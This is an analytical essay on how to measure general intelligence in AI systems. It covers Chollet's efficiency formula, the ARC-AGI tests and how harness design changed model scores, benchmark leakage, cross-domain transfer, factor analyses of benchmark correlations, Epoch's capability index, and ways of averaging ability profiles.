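
Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. Suppose a fast learner understands a task after 10 steps of a 100-step course, while a slow learner needs all 100. The fast learner's experience includes only the first 10 steps, because the rest contained no new information for it.

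Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that someone would still have to work out if they had the shortest program that fits the training examples. Chollet's formula gives this unexplained share, although his wording at one point suggests the share that the training examples explain. In the developer-aware version, that person also has the system as it was before training, so anything its developers built in reduces the difficulty.

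His example is a program that labels points on a line. It learns that −0.75 is False and that 0.15 is True. One of the shortest rules that fits is "True if the number is above 0", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is True. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, since −0.1 is 0.25 from 0.15 and 0.65 from −0.75.

Chollet concludes that preparing for surprises makes a program longer, so the simplest explanation of the past is not always enough. This conflicts somewhat with Legg and Hutter's reliance on Occam's razor. But the example is not conclusive, because the simple rule would have done better if the third point had been False.

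To illustrate the formula with made-up numbers, suppose two systems learn the same task to the same standard, with a weight and skill of 1, a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.2 of experience and scores 0.6/0.3, or 2. The second needs 0.5 and scores 0.6/0.6, or 1. If developers build the whole solution into a third system, its developer-aware difficulty is 0, so it scores 0 even though it does the task perfectly.

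That last result makes sense for a measure of learning, though it would be odd if the aim were to find a useful machine. Chollet offers the definition as a practical guide and accepts that others may be valid. The definition still depends on the choice of tasks, since the weights are subjective and he prefers tasks that matter to people. A system could also learn efficiently within only a small set of tasks. The closest thing to breadth in his framework is "scope", the set of valued tasks that a system can learn to the required standard.

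### The g-index and the information it needs

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's score is impossible to calculate exactly. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues designed the g-index as a computable version. They give the system a task in English, such as finding and playing a YouTube video or controlling a drone remotely. The system answers with a program in a special language whose programs are diagrams of ready-made steps joined by arrows.

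A scoring function compares this diagram with a reference program for the same task, without running either. The index uses the same comparison to measure how far a new task is from the nearest tasks in the training set. This replaces an impossible calculation with a feasible one, but it requires three things that an assessor of a commercial chatbot usually lacks: a reference program for every task, a language that can express them all, and a complete record of the system's training.

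The training record is the hardest of these to get. For a language model, it would have to include all the text the model learned from before anyone taught it the special language. Some tasks, such as calming an angry customer, also have no reference program. Even where one exists, a system could lose marks for solving the problem in a different but equally good way. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting the available steps. But a single ready-made step can complete much of a task, and by providing it the designers have already solved that part.

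### ARC: limiting preparation instead of measuring it

Chollet designed his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to limit how much test-takers differ in relevant knowledge and practice, though it doesn't involve calculating his formula. The puzzles require only "core knowledge", which people seem to have from birth or very early childhood, such as that objects persist, that small groups can be counted, and that shapes can be inside one another. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, and the test puzzles are supposed to be new to both the system and its developers.

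In the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after some change. In one puzzle, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has to draw the "after" grid, including choosing its size. Every cell must be right, and the solver has three attempts.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) traces systems' progress on the two earlier tests. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. A 2024 entry reached 53.5% using test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights during the test. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with puzzles that took people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. The best contest entry that year scored 24%. ARC Prize's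 *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second.

### What a solver sees in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games, because in real situations all the relevant information is rarely available at once. The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts. Nobody tells the solver what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

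The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic idea, which later levels combine with others. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also ran programs that press keys at random, and aimed for levels that such a program would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts.

A 2025 preview contest gave reason to worry about blind search. Its best entry, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). StochasticGoose had learned to predict which actions would change the screen. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the entry's approach as exploring as much as possible in the hope of hitting on a winning combination.

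Scoring therefore depends on both success and the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system that also takes 10 gets full marks. One that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human baseline. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, so a system that matches the human baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game but doesn't finish the fifth scores about 67%.

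ARC Prize bases its claim that people can solve 100% of the games on tests in which ten members of the public tried each game. The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among the people who completed it. A typical person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

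There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are for testing commercial models, and ARC Prize reserves the other half for its competition. The hidden games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones, so ARC Prize does not accept public scores as a measure of progress.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and a test version of Grok 4.20 0.10%. On 24 July, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16%.

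ARC Prize also studied how the models failed. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, then had coding assistants compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. This prompted OpenAI to examine its own model's attempts, and OpenAI attributed much of the failure to the harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticizes the harness for deleting the model's private reasoning after every action, which forced the model to reinterpret the game each time from a list of moves and short notes. It also criticizes the harness for dropping the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 frames would fit within that limit, while people take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game.

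OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising the record when it got too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than they looked, but ARC Prize's own test of the next model found a larger effect.

On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores at each reasoning level on the hidden games used to test commercial models.

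| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly matters. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

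The gap therefore seems to come mostly from memory. Astra can evidently discover the rules of these games, but much less reliably when it has to rely on its own notes. If the comparison is with people, letting the system keep its reasoning seems fair, because human testers remember theirs from one move to the next. One could still argue that the Provider Adapter does part of the test for the model, since *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, lists memory among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to test.

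The harness also doesn't appear to contain advice about the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's records depended on heavy prompt optimisation. For this test, ARC Prize instead describes storing reasoning and condensing conversations, which OpenAI also does in its ordinary products.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that researchers at Duke University designed around three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

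Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the question. The Standard harness tests every model under the same conditions, so Astra's 62.7% on it is the right figure to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from the other harness. The 99.9% is the right figure for what Astra can do with its usual software. ARC Prize has decided to publish both scores.

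With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Once a leading model works out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra's highest score cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 per attempted game for a human tester, before bonuses.

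Even 99.9% does not directly measure efficiency as Chollet defines it. His formula divides by both the system's experience and what it knew beforehand. Counting actions measures experience within a game, but nobody has measured how much of Astra's training was relevant. ARC Prize says the result is not proof of AGI.

### Does training in one domain help in others?

A list of trained abilities understates how broad a system is if training in one domain also improves results in others. Otherwise, each domain needs its own preparation. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper leans towards the second view. It argues that current reasoning models do well where they already have plenty of knowledge and where a computer can check their answers during training, and that their reasoning is tied to that knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not.

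*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open models, all given further training in reasoning, on mathematics, science, coding, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics did not show similar gains in the other areas.

The models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics but using different methods. Copies that imitated worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities, while those that learned by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, improved in other domains too.

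In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng and colleagues trained language models by trial and error on 92,000 problems from six domains. The models improved easily at mathematics, coding and science after training in other domains, but mostly needed specific training to improve at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and reasoning about tables. Cheng and colleagues link this difference to the models' original training text, which contains far more mathematics, coding and science.

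So transfer happens, but these experiments may overstate how much a model learns about an unfamiliar domain. A model that has read many science questions might improve at science after mathematical training because it has learned to use knowledge it already had, which is useful but closer to remembering than to learning a new subject. Transfer can also be negative, as when SIMA 2's science and mathematics scores fell after its game training.

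To measure transfer, an assessor should test the same model before and after training in one domain, using domains that the training left out. At least one of those domains should be rare in the original training data. Comparing two finished products can't separate the effect of that training from the effects of everything else their developers did.

### How these tests go wrong

The simplest way for such a test to fail is for its tasks or answers to leak into the training data, because the system can then memorize them. ARC Prize showed how much this matters by releasing a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game without understanding any of them.

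Test designers usually keep the tasks secret. This works fairly well, but testing a model through a company's servers means sending the hidden games to those servers, and ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk of leaks. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to do research. *Schema* (2026), which proposes a method for learning such games, uses the 25 public ones because the hidden sets are not available for general academic use. Good results on the public games may not carry over to the hidden ones. ARC Prize mentions that one prize-winning competitor did not find tests on the public games a reliable guide to the official ranking.

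Keeping test puzzles secret doesn't prevent a developer from training a model on similar ones. The developer can have the model invent and solve puzzles of the same kind, then train it on the reasoning behind the solutions that a program confirms as correct. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle may be new to the model only in its details. In Chollet's terms, a test meant to require broad generalisation would then require only local generalisation.

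The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that this has happened with the first two ARC tests, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but referred in its reasoning to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This is strong evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material, but it doesn't show how much the material raised its score. The original public puzzles had been online since 2019.

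ARC-AGI-3 responded by making the hidden games different from the public ones and from one another. It rejected a pair of games as too similar if one program that solved both was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This test is weak if applied literally. Suppose each game needs 100 lines of code and the two have 80 lines in common. One program for both would need about 120 lines, which is only 40% shorter than 200, so the pair would pass.

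There is also a case for allowing practice on similar games. A system that has played a million invented games might really have become good at learning new ones, as people who play a lot of games probably do. A high score is then fair evidence that the system can learn this kind of game, but much weaker evidence about anything else, so the system should be tested on something the practice could not have resembled. ARC Prize's post on Astra does not discuss whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games.

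This problem is more general, because one narrow format often has to represent everything unfamiliar. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Learning one of them in ten minutes may have little to do with learning Portuguese or settling into a new job. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) uses the ARC tests as diagnostic examples, not as a definition of reasoning. Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that a good benchmark should come with statistical evidence of how well it predicts success on real tasks. The main evidence of predictive power in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper is that ARC-AGI-1 registered the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, which is only one episode and concerns the earlier test.

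A narrow format can also make a system look worse than it is. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, it had already finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. According to OpenAI, it also won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ends. These are individual successes with different harnesses and no human baseline, so they don't invalidate the low score. But they suggest that the score was partly due to the set-up.

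The best reply is to use several formats that have little in common. An assessor could combine hidden ARC games, a new board game with written rules, as in general game-playing competitions, an invented notation to learn from a short manual, and an office task using unreleased software. Assessors should let people try the same tasks, count how much instruction and practice people and systems each need, and replace the tasks once developers have had a chance to study them. This takes much more work than running an old test again. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that testing 414 candidate games took 486 people and nearly 2,900 attempts.

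## Choosing between a single score and a profile of scores

An assessor who tests a system in several domains can publish all the scores, which together form the system's profile, or combine them into a single number. A single number is easier to compare and quote. How informative it is depends largely on whether systems that do well in one domain also tend to do well in the others. If so, a system's average is a good guide to its score in a particular domain, such as translation. Otherwise, an average of 60 across five domains could come from scoring 60 in all of them, or 100 in three and 0 in two.

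### Do scores in different domains rise together?

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which every test correlates positively with every other. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no tendency to rise or fall together. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

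Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation among test-takers a single number can capture. The analyst first rescales the tests so that they all have an average score of 0 and the same spread. Otherwise a test marked out of 1,000 would outweigh one marked out of 10. The first component is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from one test-taker to the next. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

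If all K tests have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component captures this share of the variation:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair among ten tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 55% of the variance. With only two tests and the same correlation, it explains 75%. Even with four unrelated tests it explains 25%, because each of the four components captures a quarter. A large percentage is therefore less impressive when it comes from only a few tests.

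Ilić and Gignac looked for a positive manifold in language models. The journal version of their study uses scores downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies, which left 591. They chose 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. One test question describes a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away, and the model has to pick the most plausible of four endings.

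Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis, which is closely related to principal component analysis but counts only the variation the tests share. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between the tests was 0.73, and one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. The usual figure for people is 40% to 50%. Models with more parameters had higher general scores, but the gains shrank as models grew. Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only accumulated knowledge.

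More recent data look similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings from different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

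A model's score on one common benchmark is a fairly good guide to its rank on another, but this may be partly because the benchmarks resemble each other. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own result this way. The 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used were all text-based and didn't measure vision, speed or memory span. Ilić and Gignac knew of no tests of these abilities that researchers consistently used on language models.

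### Why a strong general factor doesn't mean that a system is general

These correlations describe a population of models, and they can be high even if every model's abilities are very uneven. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics, and 10, 15 and 20 in remembering past conversations. The correlation is exactly 1, and the first component captures all the variation, but every model is far better at mathematics than at remembering. The first step of the analysis removes this gap by rescaling each test to an average of 0.

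A weakness that all the models share can disappear from the analysis. If every model scores 0 on a test, the scores don't vary, so the analyst has to leave the test out. The first component might then explain 90% of the variation among models that all lack the same important ability.

The result also depends on which systems are in the sample. A sample of chess engines and translation programs would show a negative correlation between chess and translation scores, since each program does one and fails at the other, while a sample of chatbots would probably show a positive correlation.

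A general factor also does not prove that the models have a single underlying ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews several explanations of why people's scores on different tests correlate that don't require one. One, which Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, is that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and the samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test uses a random 60 of them. Two tests will then share about 36 skills, which is enough to produce a correlation of about 0.6.

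There are more reasons for scores on different tests to rise together among language models than among people. Most models learn from similar internet text, newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and large models are usually better than small ones. Correlations would also be very high among people if researchers tested children aged 4 to 18 together, because the older children would do better at everything.

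Burden allows for treating such a factor as a real property of a system, just as scientists treat gravity as real without observing it directly. But there should be evidence that the factor measures what it is supposed to, and for Burden the most important evidence is whether it predicts scores on other tests.

### Krakauer's check for progress over time

Krakauer tested whether the positive manifold in language models arises merely because newer models are better. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Developers rarely report every benchmark, so 58% of the possible scores are missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.82.

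Only 19 of the models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variation in these models' scores. It would explain 56% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on five human tests with the usual correlations.

To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. A 2024 model therefore got credit only for scoring better than expected in 2024. With this adjustment, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive and averaged 0.71.

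General progress therefore accounts for some of the pattern but not most of it. Subtracting a time trend doesn't rule out the other explanations. Developers often release a large model and a smaller, cheaper version at about the same time, so the difference between them remains after the subtraction, as does the effect of shared training text.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has become weaker. He grouped the models into four periods and repeated the analysis in each, using four benchmarks because too few models had results for the science questions.

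| Period | Number of models | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He attributes the decline to specialisation. In 2023, developers were mostly building larger models using the same method, so the models improved at everything together. Later models differed more. Some reasoned at length before answering, which helped more with hard mathematics and science than with recalling facts.

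This may be right, but the 64% is very weak evidence for it. To see what chance alone could produce, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models and repeated the analysis 10,000 times. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component reached 64% in about one in twenty shuffles. Chance has even more influence with four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few for the test.

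The drop from 92% to 80% is based on slightly more data, but benchmarks becoming too easy could explain part of it. Once most models score over 90% on school mathematics, the remaining differences are small and partly random, so they correlate less with anything else. When Krakauer added the models one at a time without dropping the older ones, the first component stayed above 90% throughout.

He also reports signs of trade-offs between skills. After he subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark scores, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that gains in one area, such as knowledge, come with losses in another, such as programming.

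The subtraction itself produces most of this result. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in the first component, so the remainders of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own general level on one benchmark must therefore be below it on another. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the average correlation is about −0.25 whether or not improving one skill weakens another. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53), so models may have a modest tendency to be good at one pair or the other.

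### Epoch's index and what it leaves out

The Epoch Capabilities Index attempts to put all models on a single scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. No model has results on all of them, so the method estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together, much as in item response theory. It can compare two models with no benchmark in common through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. This allows comparisons between models released years apart, even after the older benchmarks have become too easy.

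On Epoch AI's index, the original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) 153, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162.5. The margins of error are a few points either way, so Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7, could easily be due to chance.

The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it would be meaningless to say that Fable 5 is 29% more capable than GPT-4. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. The essay *General capability* adds that the spacing between values depends on the assumptions of the statistical model behind the index. The same is true of IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100.

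The index also can't measure breadth, since it assumes that each model has one level of capability. Two models with the same index may have quite different strengths. The index's median correlation with its component benchmarks is 0.90, but Epoch AI reports a correlation of only 0.46 for one of them. For someone who mainly cares about what that benchmark measures, its own score is more useful than the index.

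Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single number misses. The first component of Epoch's data gave all the benchmarks positive and fairly similar weights. It captured about half the variation, much less than in Krakauer's small set of benchmarks. Epoch had to fill in missing scores from the most similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

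The second component was barely distinguishable from what random data would give. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work unaided, and worse at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Some contrast of this kind was inevitable. The first component's weights are all positive, and the second component has to be uncorrelated with the first, so some of the second's weights must be negative. But the method does not require one company's models to cluster at one end. That they do suggests that the component reflects a real difference in what the two companies worked on.

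The post compares two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Claude's profile is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

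In the deep world, a high index would be a good reason to expect success in a domain that nobody had trained the model for, whereas in the contingent world it would only show that the developer had worked on many domains. The mixed results of the transfer experiments described earlier suggest that reality is somewhere between the two.

Researchers disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* compares a study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with work by Ilić and Gignac that found one and work by Epoch that found two. It attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models studied and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little. The number of factors is therefore probably not a stable property of language models.

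Time horizons are easier to interpret than an index because their unit is time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model had a horizon of two hours in programming and two minutes in operating a computer by looking at the screen, the gap would be a factor of 60. When METR compared domains in 2025, it found much shorter horizons for this kind of computer use than for software and mathematics. A single horizon, usually from software tasks, hides such gaps. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a machine, because some tasks that take people a long time, such as long calculations, are easy for a computer.

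### A score in ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports both a profile of scores and a total. The paper defines an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of factor analysis. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing are below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning are at the bottom.

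The test has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
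| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
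| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 has what researchers call a jagged profile. It got full marks in mathematics, including calculus, but none for storing new memories, which includes recalling the gist of a story later and sticking to a user's preferences over time. Most people would find the memory tasks much easier than the calculus.

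The two profiles also show why correlations between benchmarks can be misleading. No domain score fell from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the scores that changed all rose together. But both models scored 0 for memory storage, so an analysis of the variation between them would have left that domain out.

Each domain's contribution to the total is capped, so superhuman skill in one domain can't make up for failure in another. A system that proves new theorems gets the same 10% for mathematics as one that matches an educated adult. A system reaches 100% only with full marks in every domain, but a total of 90% could come from a small weakness in every domain or from no ability at all in one.

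The list of domains comes from a psychological theory, which makes it somewhat independent of arguments about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers this an advantage, since nobody can drop the domains in which a favoured system does badly without openly changing the definition. But it notes that the test only requires a system to cover the ten domains, not to succeed under new conditions. A developer could in principle train a model on each kind of question, which is the problem the ARC games were meant to prevent.

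But the theory doesn't determine the weights or which abilities to include. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their ten-domain test to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or motors. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), this removes six of the theory's 16 broad abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the total weight to a single domain for sensing and movement, and splits the other half among cognitive domains. A chatbot with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50% on that test, while the ten-domain test wouldn't penalise it for lacking a body.

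A test designed for people may also measure something different in another kind of test-taker. Burden gives the example of a dog failing a written intelligence test because it can't read. The scores for the ten domains may have a similar problem. GPT-5's 4% for working memory is an average of full marks for text, none for sound, a quarter of the marks for images and half for tasks that combine them. A profile that shows only the 4% hides these differences, just as a total score can.

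The harness also affects the scores, since a model that saves notes between conversations and reads them at the right time might earn some of the marks for long-term memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their test as a specification, not a fixed set of questions with automatic marking. Anyone can assess a system by hand and use better tests as they appear. This makes the definition less likely to become outdated, but two assessors could reach different totals for the same model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is for a 2025 model, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate for the leading models of 2026.

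### Which average to use

An assessor who wants a single number still has to choose how to average the profile. Suppose a system scores 90 in two domains and 10 in a third. Three common averages give very different results:

- The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three: (90 + 90 + 10)/3 = 63.
- The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the cube root: ∛(90 × 90 × 10) = 43.
- The harmonic mean divides three by the sum of the reciprocals: 3/(1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10) = 25.

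A second system scores 60 in all three domains, so all its averages are 60. It ranks second on the arithmetic mean and first on the other two.

Which system is better depends on how the work combines the domains. If the scores are chances of success and a third of the jobs fall in each domain, the uneven system completes 63% of the jobs and the even one 60%. But if every job has one step in each of the three domains and fails if any step fails, the uneven system completes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%, and the even one about 22%. The geometric mean always ranks systems in the same order as this second calculation, because both depend on the product of the scores.

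Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence is more like the second case. Abilities depend on one another, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs somewhere to store what one has learned. The arithmetic mean lets a system offset a complete failure in one domain with good scores in others. Fourati therefore proposes a measure that rewards balance, using a family of averages that includes all three above:

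M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

Here, s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains, and p controls how heavily a low score counts. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p approaches −∞. To avoid choosing a single value of p, Fourati averages M(p) over all p from −1 to 1.

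The results for the two profiles are below. Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the figure in the table of domains.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 looks more than halfway to AGI on the first measure and less than a quarter of the way on the last. Fourati considers even the 24% optimistic, because the domain scores are arithmetic means. Using a geometric mean within each domain lowers GPT-5's auditory score from about 60% to almost zero, since it scored zero on rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing the sounds within words.

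These figures are much less reliable than they look, because GPT-5 scores 0 in one domain and, strictly, a single 0 makes the geometric mean 0. Fourati gets 16% by replacing each 0 with the equivalent of a 0.0001% score. This choice is arbitrary and has a large effect. If the replacement were 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% and the coherence-based measure about 36%, although no test could reliably tell a score of 1% from one of 0.0001%.

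The measure is also very sensitive to the first signs of an ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but its coherence-based score would rise from 24% to about 55%. That jump might be justified if the lack of memory held back every other ability. But the formula would produce the same jump if the missing domain were auditory processing, which most office work hardly needs.

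A deaf mathematician might score 0% on auditory processing and 100% in the other nine domains. The arithmetic mean would be 90%, but the geometric mean would be 0% unless the zero were replaced with a small positive number. It would be absurd to conclude that the mathematician has no general intelligence. Dividing the domains more finely would give more people a score of zero, because almost everyone lacks some narrow ability.

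As outside support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2 is close to the 24%, and GPT-4's score of about 6% on a hard set of language tasks is close to its 7%. This compares two models using two different tests, and the percentages have different meanings. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen to 90%, and nobody has shown that the coherence-based measure rose with them.

Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and sensibly recommends publishing the arithmetic mean alongside the stricter measure. The curve of M(p) is also useful in itself. If it is nearly flat, the choice of average hardly matters. If it drops steeply, the system has a serious weakness somewhere, though readers would have to look at the profile to find out where.

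### When an uneven system is good enough

The main objection to penalising unevenness is that people choose which work to give a system. A company can use the system with scores of 90, 90 and 10 only in its two strong domains, and leave the third to an employee or another program. For that work, it is a better choice than the system that scores 60 everywhere, even though the latter has the higher geometric and harmonic means. Pocket calculators, for example, have been useful for decades even though they would score zero in almost every domain.

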